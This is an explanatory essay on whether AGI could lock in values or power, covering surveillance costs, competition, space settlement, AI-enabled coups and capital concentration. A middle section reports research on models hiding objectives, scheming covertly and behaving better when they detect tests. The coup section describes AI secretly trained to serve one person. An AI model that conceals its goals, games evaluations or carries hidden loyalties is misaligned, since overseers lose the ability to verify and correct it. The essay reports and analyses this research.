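Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An institution run by AI should face a much lower risk. Germs can't infect computers, and large asteroids and volcanic eruptions kill mostly by filling the sky with dust, which machines running on nuclear power could wait a few years to clear. In one or two billion years the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, and several billion years later it will probably swallow the planet. To survive that, the institution would have to move to other stars, with agreed rules for settling differences between distant colonies.

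People could threaten the institution by refusing to work for it or by attacking it. Refusal would achieve nothing if AI systems produced the energy, fought the wars and did the paperwork. Finnveden and colleagues describe an extreme way to prevent attacks: assigning an AGI to each person to watch them at all times. They think this would use only a small share of the economy's capacity, because they expect computing to become much cheaper and the world much richer.

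They don't work out the total, but their figures allow it. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. One such watcher for everyone on Earth would have cost

8 billion people × $10 × 8,760 hours ≈ $700 trillion a year

or about seven times world output at the time. The newer H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so two and a half of them can replace the original eight. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for October 2026, $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. The B200 is faster again, but its implied rental price in late November was $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table assumes a world output of about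 $120 trillion in 2026.

| Chips per watcher | Price per watcher-hour | Yearly cost for 8 billion people | Multiple of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | $10.00 | $700 trillion | 7 |
| 2.5 H100s, transactions, 2026 | $6.85 | $480 trillion | 4 |
| 2.5 H100s, advertised, 2026 | $8.83 | $620 trillion | 5 |
| 1.1 B200s, 2026 | $10.47 | $730 trillion | 6 |

On the lowest of these figures, the price of a watcher has fallen by only about a third in four years. Finnveden and colleagues cite a historical fall by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would have at least halved the price over the same period. Rents have recently risen. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median advertised price of chips released between 2020 and 2023 at $1.35 an hour in October 2024 and $1.60 in November 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 rents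 rose 54% during 2026, while Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports 35% from the same market data. Both say that even the old A100 became more expensive. Rents depend on demand as well as on the cost of making chips, so these rises probably reflect a shortage more than an end to technical progress.

For universal watching to cost 1% of today's world output, the price of a watcher would have to fall below two cents an hour, about 1/400 of the cheapest 2026 figure. That would take about ten years at the fast historical rate and more than thirty at the slow one. If AGI also made the world ten times richer, a 40-fold fall would be enough. Eight billion watchers would also need 20 billion H100s, which would draw about 14 terawatts, roughly four times the world's present electricity generation.

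An institution could probably manage with far less. Simple software could screen recordings and pass one hour in a hundred to an AGI. Even at 2026 prices, that would cut the bill to about $5 trillion, or 4% of world output, plus the cost of the screening. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. If its AI staff were truly loyal, it might not need to control what people believe. The cost of surveillance is therefore not a strong objection. A greater difficulty is that an AGI may not understand what a more capable system is doing, so the institution would have to keep its own AI at the frontier, perhaps by banning anything better.

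### Feasible, but how likely?

These arguments concern whether such an institution is possible, not whether anyone would build one. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrives, since stable enough systems might take longer to develop. They also suspect that the elaborate measures they describe may be unnecessary. If people stopped ageing, no major inventions remained to be made and AI systems were easy to align with any goal, values might stop changing without anyone planning it.

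Finnveden and colleagues offer some reasons to expect attempts to build such an institution. AGI could speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would need a far more stable order just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. Making that order last longer might then take few extra resources. Groups that disagreed could also jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise, so they wouldn't have to trust each other to keep it. Finnveden and colleagues see getting everyone to agree as a much larger obstacle than finding the resources.

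They call the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability there, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology if these threatened its values. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments support a probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

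The exceptions apply mainly to the longest periods and do little to weaken the claim that such an institution could last millions of years. Besides meeting stronger aliens or running out of usable resources, it could face something unknown in the next trillion years, since physicists have studied the universe for only a few centuries. The cited models suggest that first contact with aliens is probably billions of years away.

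The claim about millions of years instead depends on the less certain middle step. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its risk of failure must be only about 1 in 14,000 per century. Someone would have to watch it run for about 42,000 centuries without a failure to show, with 95% confidence and by observation alone, that the risk is that low. Simulations could cover many of those centuries quickly, but they would include only the kinds of crisis that the testers thought of. Confidence in the institution would therefore have to come from understanding how its AI systems work.

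Karnofsky's most vivid example of lock-in was a virtual world of digital people that resets itself whenever some key feature changes. In a Cold Takes post, he concedes that lock-in is a weak point, calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy", and notes that it was backed only by Riedel's informal notes, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail.

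He was "far from confident" in this reasoning, but thought that most of his "most important century" argument would survive without it. If AI takes over scientific and technological progress this century, people now alive would still have the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He worried more that advanced AI might not change the world quickly, or even very much. His reply shows that much of the wider debate doesn't depend on lock-in, but it gives no further reason to expect lock-in. He also thought that military competition might keep the world changing even if every other source of instability disappeared.

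### Can anyone check an AI system's goals?

The first objection to the middle step is that nobody has solved alignment. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if alignment stays unsolved, misaligned AI would probably take control. That doesn't help a hegemon with a constitution to protect, because before handing over the army, it needs to know that the AGI has the goal of enforcing that constitution.

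Investigators can sometimes uncover a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. This is encouraging for the hegemon, which would have full access. However, the researchers had planted the objective themselves, so they could tell the teams whether they were right. If a goal arose by accident in training, nobody would already know the answer.

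Finnveden and colleagues foresaw that a system may act differently if it can tell it is being tested, and tests of behaviour have since run into this problem. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained models to follow explicit rules against covert misbehaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained models' output also included more statements that they were probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself made them behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

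In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, because in early trials the model mentioned being tested so often that further results would have shown little.

Finnveden and colleagues had suggested altering an AI system's beliefs directly to see what it would do if it were sure that no one was testing it. Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals linked to recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases. This suggests that the method can reveal misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss, though it depends on finding the right signals.

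Developers today therefore can't verify the goals of their most capable systems well enough to build a permanent institution on them. A rich and patient institution with AGI-level investigators and no competitors might still manage it, but this depends heavily on progress in reading a system's internal computations, because systems that were better at faking their goals would pass most behavioural tests. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that such an institution could eventually develop a highly transparent AGI, and the experiments so far give little reason to be much more confident.

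Whether rivals could share a lock-in would also depend on their ability to verify the goals of each other's AI systems. MacAskill describes two countries that sign a permanent treaty and align all their military and police AI with it. Each might have good reasons to hide its systems' goals from the other.

### When the meaning of a goal changes

A constitution might forbid cruel punishment, guarantee every person a vote and protect private property. After ten thousand years of new technology, it may be unclear whether slowing a digital prisoner's mind is cruel, what counts as a person, or who owns a copy of someone's memories. If the founders had no definite answers to these questions, the institution can preserve their concepts exactly and still have none.

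Asking copies of the original mind helps only if the copies understand the question. A mind from 2050 would have to learn a great deal about the world of 12050 before answering, and what it learned first might affect its answer. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, so they want several copies with different briefings. If all the copies agree, the order in which they learned things probably didn't matter. If they split eleven to nine, a majority vote would still produce a ruling, but the ruling would be hard to describe as what the founders intended.

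It is also hard to tell drift from learning. Suppose an AI judge with centuries of experience concludes that a punishment the founders accepted is cruel, and a fresh copy of the original judge disagrees. The experienced judge might have drifted, or it might have noticed something the founders would also have seen if they had lived longer. If the institution always sided with the original, it would prevent drift but could not correct its founders' mistakes. Siding with the better-informed mind would allow correction, but the institution's values could then move a long way through small, reasonable steps.

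The engineering does not determine which rule is right, so the founders would have to choose one. They could also allow change only through approved routes such as voting, but even this could fail. Finnveden and colleagues point out in a footnote that an institution might be meant to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If people came to want a different institution, it would have to give up one of these three aims.

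These problems count more against the claim that someone could preserve exact values than against the claim that someone could preserve rough ones. A ban on weapons of mass destruction would survive much dispute about borderline cases. A dictator's rule might too, if the only requirement were that he stay in charge. A subtle moral philosophy would be much harder to preserve.

### When every copy fails at once

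In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. The computers were spread around the world, but they all ran the same program. Keeping copies far apart protects them from earthquakes and fires but not from a flaw they share.

A flaw shared by every site greatly increases the calculated risk of failure. Suppose that an institution has ten sites, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given century. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is 1 in 10²⁰. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that one bug disables every site, the total risk rises to almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and adding more sites of the same kind would make no difference. The possibility of such a bug lowers the institution's chance of surviving a million years from near certainty to 37%.

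The institution could use several independently designed AIs, so that no single bug affected them all. But each new design would need its own proof of alignment, and the designs could disagree about what the constitution means. The institution could instead test every update on a few machines first and keep old versions ready, as careful companies already do. That would catch faults that appear immediately, but a fault that lay dormant for a century could spread everywhere before anyone noticed.

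A deliberate attack is worse, because an attacker looks for the flaws that all the copies share. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about military threats to a dominant institution is cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised world that it couldn't do in a divided one. Their best reply is that the institution would control nearly all the computing power and expertise needed for such an attack. This makes an outside attack unlikely, but the institution could still be attacked by any of its own systems whose loyalty it had misjudged.

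### The cost of standing still

A sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider new ideas that threatened its values. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways it could do this. It could keep its AI systems away from particular arguments that had changed the minds of earlier copies, halt philosophy altogether, or, at the extreme, stop technological and social change so that no situation arose that the founders hadn't already covered.

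This is why Finnveden and colleagues are so confident that such an institution could last millions of years. An institution that never learns has few ways to drift, and it can test its systems thoroughly because the future will look like the past. But it would lose any moral progress its people might have made, including the discovery that the founders had been badly wrong. Deutsch's objection that static societies can't cope with unforeseen problems also applies fully. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the natural dangers on Earth are few, well understood and survivable with known technology. This is plausible for asteroids and volcanoes but harder to establish for undiscovered threats.

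An institution that stopped all progress before it could travel to other stars would be trapped on Earth when the Sun destroyed the planet. To last for trillions of years, an institution would have to allow enough scientific progress to make interstellar travel possible, and then protect its values from any other discoveries made along the way.

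## Arguments from competition and natural selection

The engineering case for lock-in assumes an institution that has uncontested power. If rivals remain, an institution with perfectly loyal AI staff could still lose a war or slowly fall behind a faster-growing society. The economist Robin Hanson expects such competition to keep changing values, and he fears that any power strong enough to stop the competition could itself freeze values.

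In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects to using the term "value lock-in" for both takeover and selection. In a takeover, an immortal power with stable values conquers the world and prevents any departure from its wishes. Under selection, many groups compete in a stable environment until the fittest values become the most common.

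MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern takeover, and Hanson thinks MacAskill relies too heavily on AI systems never having to die. Immortals can still compete. Bacteria do, and until recently biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal. Immortality doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Hanson concludes that MacAskill's argument requires a single AI system to improve so fast that it overpowers everyone else. He doubts that this scenario, often called "foom", will happen.

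His examples show that immortality isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence about an institution designed to resist change. Such an institution might be able to consult exact copies of its founders, which no city has ever been able to do. Takeover also doesn't require foom, because a coalition of great powers could reach dominance by agreement.

Hanson criticised Karnofsky for neglecting competition. Karnofsky replied in the Cold Takes post on lock-in, which suggests three ways military competition might end. An AI developer with a lead of a few months might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and dominate the world. The major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty. Or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack.

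### How selection works

Selection on values needs variation, inheritance and unequal growth. Groups must hold different values, pass them on to their successors or copies, and gain resources at different rates because of them. If these conditions hold, the values that spread fastest take over, whether or not anyone wants them to. Suppose that one group's resources grow faster than everyone else's by s per year. If x is its share of the world's resources, then

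x(t) / (1 − x(t)) = [x(0) / (1 − x(0))] · e^(st)

The table shows how long the group would take to grow from 0.1% of the world's resources to half.

| Growth advantage | Time to reach half |
|---|---|
| 1% a year | 690 years |
| 0.1% a year | 6,900 years |
| 0.0001% a year | 6.9 million years |

An advantage too small for historians to notice could therefore overturn an order that was supposed to last ten million years, if the advantage persisted and there was always room to grow.

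A dominant institution has to remove at least one of the three conditions. It could reduce variation by correcting errors and checking for drift. Finnveden and colleagues note that germs evolve because they sometimes copy their genes wrongly, and that an AI-run institution could make such errors extremely rare. Some variation would remain, because systems in different jobs learn different things.

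Removing inheritance would be self-defeating, because the institution needs its own values to pass intact from one generation of AI to the next. Accurate copying also helps any fitter rival that does appear, because copying errors no longer erode the rival's advantage.

Unequal growth is the most practical target for the institution, which gives the institution a further reason to stop people from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. Dissenters who escaped could grow for thousands of years beyond its reach and return as its equals.

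### Values that cost something to keep

Companies and countries that race to build AI have a reason to cut corners on safety, because caution slows them down. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) argues that the same pressure applies to anything people value that makes them less competitive. Dafoe calls the result "value erosion" and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality. His later handbook chapter (Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who prepared to tell Congress that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

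Competition can erode a group's values without conquest. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that pressure from a fitter group eventually forces the others to adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. A country that cares about privacy might keep its territory and its people but give up privacy to stay competitive.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen an "evolutionary future". He argues that agriculture arose this way. In principle, a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage could each stop the process, and he finds it difficult to see what else could.

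In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that even if alignment is solved and everyone's AI does exactly what its owner wants, people who care about beauty or preventing suffering might lose to those with "locust-like" value systems, who pursue growth and power for their own sake.

History seems to count against this, because life has improved for most people over two centuries of fierce military and economic competition. Dafoe replies that earlier technological revolutions, such as farming, did not obviously make people better off. Industrialisation was different because machines made human labour more valuable, and states gained strength from educated, free and supportive citizens. If AI replaces that labour and governments no longer need their citizens' support, the trend could reverse.

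Dafoe's explanation fits both periods, but it narrows his claim. Competition erodes only those values that put their holders at a net disadvantage, and freedom has recently been a net advantage. Whether freedom would remain an advantage after AGI is a separate forecast, and Dafoe says that the mechanisms need much more study.

The extent of the erosion also depends on whether better performance keeps bringing an advantage. Dafoe observes that once a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional warheads add little, so it can stop building them. He thinks each improvement in AI may continue to bring an advantage. As an example of nuclear restraint, he said China had kept its arsenal below 300 warheads for nearly six decades. China has since built hundreds more, so even nuclear competition may level off less reliably than he assumed.

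### Could values stop affecting who wins?

In the past, a group's values often affected its strength. Soldiers who believed in their cause fought harder, and some religions encouraged larger families. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could change this. If people can easily align AI with any goal, and AI systems are equally good at planning, making money and building weapons whatever their goals, then a monastery's AI should run a factory as well as a conqueror's. In the formula, s would be zero and shares would not change.

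However, equal ability doesn't guarantee equal growth. A monastery that spends half its income on prayer will fall behind a conqueror who reinvests everything. The monastery could also reinvest everything and postpone prayer until the competition ended. This would work if the competition did end and the monks cared only about the total amount of prayer over all time. But the strategy isn't open to people who want to relieve suffering today, or whose values forbid them to threaten anyone.

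By the same formula, the argument that a dominant coalition could ignore its rivals' small advantages holds only in the short run. A coalition with 999 times its rival's resources, growing 0.1% a year more slowly, would lose its lead in about 6,900 years. With a million times its rival's resources, it would keep its lead only twice as long, because the time depends on the logarithm of the initial resource ratio. A large lead can therefore produce a very long lock-in only if the coalition uses it to stop rivals from growing.

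MacAskill's book suggests international rules to prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law prevents one company from dominating a market. It also proposes a "long reflection", in which people would spend centuries debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Any body that could enforce such rules would need the power to overrule every country, which is the kind of power Hanson fears and much of what a takeover would require.

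Hanson accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if central organisations or global mobs regulated competition. He suspects that many people support regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He doesn't count MacAskill among them, but says that MacAskill doesn't consider the danger of his own proposals.

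That last criticism is a little unfair, because Hanson himself quotes MacAskill's "lock-in paradox", that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But recognising the paradox doesn't solve it, and anyone who wants a regulator still has to explain what would stop it from extending its power. Hanson offers no estimate of how fast values would converge either way.

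### Dividing space without a single ruler

A lasting order may not need a regulator or a ruler under defence-dominance, a condition in which holding territory or power is much easier than taking it. MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, whoever first acquires them could keep them indefinitely. On Earth, periods of defence-dominance have always ended. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them.

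If whoever reached a star system first could claim it, the groups with the most power when space settlement began would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed procedure might rest on mistaken principles. Owners could later sell or give away their systems, but MacAskill thinks the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

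He also thinks the division could come soon after AI begins to accelerate technological progress. He estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

MacAskill's argument requires defence to stay dominant until civilisation reaches technological maturity, and to be dominant then too. If attackers gained the advantage for even a few centuries before then, they could redistribute everything. At maturity, nobody could invent a weapon that changed the balance, so whichever side had the advantage would keep it.

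Nobody knows which side that would be. Distance should help defenders, who could draw on the energy of a whole star while invaders would have only what they brought with them. But if ships are easy to send between stars, weapons are too. A one-tonne object moving at 99% of the speed of light has about as much energy as 130,000 megatons of TNT, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons combined. Such an object could wreck a planet's surface without helping the attacker occupy it, so settlements might be safe from conquest but still vulnerable to blackmail.

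Defence-dominance also fixes only who owns a star system, and the owners' values could still change. For values to last, each owner would need a way to keep its own society stable. Defence-dominance does prevent unequal growth, because once all the territory is claimed and nobody can take it, a faster-growing society has nowhere to expand.

### Settlers and aliens

Selection could be very strong until all the territory has been claimed. In a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson argued that selection may eventually determine how settlers at the edge of an expanding civilisation behave. The settlers who reach new stars first also launch the next expeditions, so anything that speeds up their spread becomes more common at the frontier, regardless of what the original settlers wanted.

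Even a small difference in speed would matter. If one fleet leaves at 9.9% of the speed of light and another follows a century later at 10%, the second overtakes the first after 10,000 years, about 990 light-years from home. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so the faster fleet would reach most of it first. This advantage shrinks as fleets approach the speed of light. A fleet travelling at 99.999% of that speed with a one-year head start could cross the galaxy before anyone caught up.

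Finnveden and colleagues think that settlers need not diverge if each expedition carries the same stable values. This would require extremely reliable copying. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if each had one settlement and one settlement in a billion ended up with different values, there would be about 100 deviant settlements. A few might be enough for selection to begin if they could expand into unclaimed space faster than the rest, but they would hardly matter if everything had already been claimed and was easy to defend.

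Lock-in could also follow selection. Competition at the frontier might favour the settlers most eager to expand, and defence-dominance might then preserve their values for as long as the stars lasted.

Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet competing aliens in roughly a billion years, so permanent rule isn't realistic. Finnveden and colleagues, who already make an exception for aliens, expect the outcome to depend on whether anyone can invade or destroy occupied territory. They note that the expansion of the universe should put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach in about 150 billion years. An institution that controlled its own cluster of galaxies by then would never face outsiders again.

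### A predictable result of competition

Endless competition could still produce a predictable future. Karnofsky describes a world of "predictable competitive dynamics", in which the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings come to populate most of the galaxy. He sees a similar prediction in Hanson's criticism, since Hanson expects populations to grow until nearly everyone has to work almost constantly to survive. Rulers and borders might keep changing in such a world, but the kinds of values people held would not. On the definition Finnveden and colleagues use, this would count as a lock-in if people could have prevented it, but not if it was always inevitable, because then there was never any uncertainty to remove.

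Selection doesn't always lead to a stable outcome, however. Male side-blotched lizards in California use three mating strategies, each of which tends to beat one of the others and lose to the third, so the most common strategy keeps changing. Competing value systems could follow a similar cycle, in which conquerors defeat traders, traders outgrow isolationists, and isolationists outlast conquerors. Karnofsky also allows for "true dynamism", an unpredictable future that people might have to deliberately protect from both rulers and unrestrained competition.

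Experiments could help resolve some of these disagreements. Researchers could give equally capable AI systems different goals and moral constraints, then have them run competing businesses for long periods. If the constrained systems' businesses consistently grew more slowly, that would support Dafoe and Hanson. Finding no measurable difference would strengthen the case made by Finnveden and colleagues, though no feasible experiment could detect a disadvantage of one part in a million per year. Researchers could also place copies of one system in very different environments and see whether their goals changed in similar ways, since shared changes would be harder to remove by majority vote than random ones.

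Takeover would look more likely if the leading AI developer's advantage grew as AI did more of the research, and less likely if rivals kept catching up within months. The most useful result on the division of space would be a physical analysis comparing the resources needed to destroy a well-prepared settlement with those needed to protect it. If attack took fewer resources than defense at the limits of technology, MacAskill's route to a lasting order without a single ruler would fail unless the owners could enforce a treaty.

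## Whether those in power when advanced AI arrives could keep it

An order can outlast the people who run it, as the office of Chinese emperor did. Whether the people now in power could stay there depends on the kind of power they hold. A single ruler has to keep control of the army, stay alive and go on wanting the job. A small group, such as a ruling committee or the leaders of an AI company, also has to keep its members from turning on each other. A family can survive the death of any member, but it usually divides its property among more heirs in each generation and can't be sure what they will do with it. The owners of capital (shares, machines, buildings and other productive property) don't need to command anyone or even know each other, but they need somebody to enforce their claims.

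An age cohort, such as everyone born between 1960 and 2000, doesn't make decisions as a group, and its members disagree about almost everything. "A generation holds power" could mean that its members have most of the votes and offices, that they own most of the wealth, or that their past decisions still bind people born later. Any of these could be true without anyone having planned it.

Suppose that people stopped ageing, nobody died, and births added 1% a year to the population. The people alive at the start would be a minority after about 70 years and could eventually be outvoted. They could still own most of the wealth, unless they gave it away or younger people found a way to earn it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why earning it might be impossible. Young people now invest part of their wages, and those savings pay for equipment that raises the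 next generation's wages. If machines did all the work, young people would have little to invest and would own mostly what older people gave them.

### Rulers who need no supporters

In a 1741 essay, the philosopher David Hume argued that rulers depend only on opinion for support, because the people they govern are always stronger. He accepted that a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but said the emperor still had to persuade his own guards.

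Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on their people. Rulers have needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to fund it. Autonomous machines might replace the soldiers and police, software might replace most of the officials, and the state might raise its revenue from data centres instead of wages. People would then have little bargaining power, even if they still voted. The title comes from James Madison, who doubted that written limits on power, or "parchment barriers", would restrain anyone by themselves. Ball works at OpenAI, one of the companies that could end up holding such power, though he says the views are his own.

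Removing one kind of dependence may not be enough. The Shah of Iran drew most of his government's revenue from oil, so he needed taxpayers much less than most rulers do. His regime still collapsed in February 1979, when the army declared itself neutral. A ruler with a robot army might still depend on the engineers who maintained it, or on a foreign factory that made its chips. Ball's argument applies fully only when no group of people could bring the regime down by refusing to work.

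Someone might also use AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. In the first, a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. An officer ordered to arrest the parliament can refuse, but a machine built to obey the president would not. In the second, someone who helps to develop an AI system secretly trains it to serve them while it appears to serve its users. If that system helped to build later ones, including military systems, it could pass the loyalty on. In the third, a few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy. The plotters wouldn't necessarily have to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

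An openly loyal army helps whoever is already in office, while secret loyalties in AI systems help whoever controls their training. A president who automated the army with a company's models would no longer depend on soldiers' cooperation, but might lose power to the company. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on scenarios, but there is good historical evidence that coups and crackdowns can fail when soldiers refuse to cooperate.

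Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work. People can matter because production depends on them or because they can cause destruction, and AI may give more people the means to cause it, for example with engineered viruses. They suggest that, with some imagination, a political system might spread enough of this power for everyone to have a say in the laws. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. He added that if such threats worked, rulers would have a strong reason to watch, confine or reduce the population. His objection seems right, because a threat protects people only if rulers can't prevent it more easily than they can give in to it, and the same AI that replaced the police would make prevention easier.

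### Why owners of capital might pull ahead

Owners of capital could in principle keep power without a coup. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become increasingly concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns, and that only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt this.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. A worker gets little use from a third hammer. So as owners accumulated equipment, each extra piece earned less, while workers became more valuable because they were scarce. Capital's share of income in developed countries has been between 20% and 40%, with no long-run trend toward 100%.

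Machines that could do every job would remove this limit, because robots could operate the extra hammers. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and income would become about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

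Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising, because the rich would probably go on saving more of their income and finding better investments. If all owners saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would instead settle at some very high level. Private companies, which most small investors can't buy into, now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. New founders have often displaced old fortunes, but this would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that existing investors owned. Almost everything would then eventually belong to those among the richest people at the transition, or their heirs, who saved the most and invested for long-run growth.

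The winners might be a much smaller group than today's rich. In *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith argues that the leading AI companies could keep high profits because many uses of AI are contests. If thieves attack a bank with the best available model, the bank has to pay for one at least as good. The same may be true of lawsuits, financial trading and fraud prevention. In late 2025 Smith had wondered whether AI would become a low-profit industry like airlines, and in April 2026 he still thought Google and Chinese developers might catch up and drive prices down. That his view changed within a few months shows how hard it is to predict who the owners would be.

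### The arithmetic of a fortune

Whether an owner keeps a constant share of the world's wealth depends on three numbers. Let r be the yearly return on the fortune, s the fraction of that return the owner reinvests, and g the growth rate of total wealth. The owner's share then changes each year at a rate of roughly

s · r − g

Suppose r and g are both 20% and the owner reinvests 95% of the returns. The fortune grows at 19% a year, so its share of total wealth falls by 1% a year. With continuous compounding, also used in the calculations below, the fortune is about 180 million times larger after a century, but its share is 37% of what it was. After a thousand years, the share is about 1/22,000 of its original size.

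Few owners would need to spend that much. Someone with $10 billion would receive $2 billion a year and have to spend $100 million of it to reach 5%. But taxes and division among heirs can reduce a fortune far more than spending can. The table keeps g at 20% and assumes that the owner reinvests 95% of the after-tax return.

| Case | Yearly change in share | Share after a century, compared with the start |
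|---|---|---|
| Return of 20%, no tax | −1% | 37% |
| Return of 22%, no tax | +0.9% | 246% |
| Return of 20%, taxed at 10% | −2.9% | 5.5% |
| The same tax, with the number of heirs doubling every 35 years | −4.9% for each heir | 0.8% for each heir |

An advantage of two percentage points in returns is therefore enough to turn a slow decline into growth. The obstacles are greater in an ordinary economy, because spending takes up more of the returns. Mankiw (2015), in *Yes, r > g. So What?*, estimated that because of spending, taxes and division among heirs, the return on capital (r) would have to exceed the economy's growth rate (g) by about seven percentage points for inherited fortunes to keep growing relative to the economy.

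Expropriation works differently, because it usually takes everything at once. If every family had a 1% chance each year of losing its whole fortune, the average family's share would fall as fast as in the first row of the table. But after a century, about 37 families in 100 would still have their whole fortune, and the rest would have lost everything. So a few dynasties can last a very long time even when the average share is low.

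If capital earned all income, total wealth would grow only through reinvestment. If every owner earned 20% and reinvested 95% of it, g would be 19% and nobody's share would change. Our owner therefore loses share only to others who reinvest more or earn more. This is selection among competing groups again, with thrift as the advantage. Over centuries it favours whoever saves the most, and a moderately rich person who spent almost nothing could eventually overtake a billionaire's extravagant descendants.

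Families that understood this would try to stop their heirs from spending the capital quickly. Trammell and Patel expect more trusts that forbid it, perhaps with AI trustees that nobody could persuade to relent, and they expect charitable foundations to grow in importance. American law requires most foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel consider this rule almost meaningless if returns are many times higher, but the formula suggests it would still matter, because a foundation's share of wealth depends on the difference between its growth and everyone else's. If everyone else reinvested everything, a foundation that lost five percentage points of growth a year to the rule would keep less than 1% of its original share after a century, whether the return was 20% or 100%. The rule would be meaningless only if foundations could evade it, which Trammell and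 Patel say they largely can.

### Would ownership still count?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would ever take all income, arguing that this requires one of two extreme conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital grows without limit relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, investors' returns must cover the falling value of their machines and compensate them for waiting to spend, however much capital they already have. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a further 3%, the return must stay above 33% forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, and capital's share might level off at 70% or 80%.

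This is a good objection to the claim that wages would become a negligible part of income, but owners with 80% of all income could still dominate a society. Obsolescence matters more for whether the same owners remain dominant. Machines that lose 30% of their value each year lose half of it in about two years, so an owner would have to keep choosing the right replacements.

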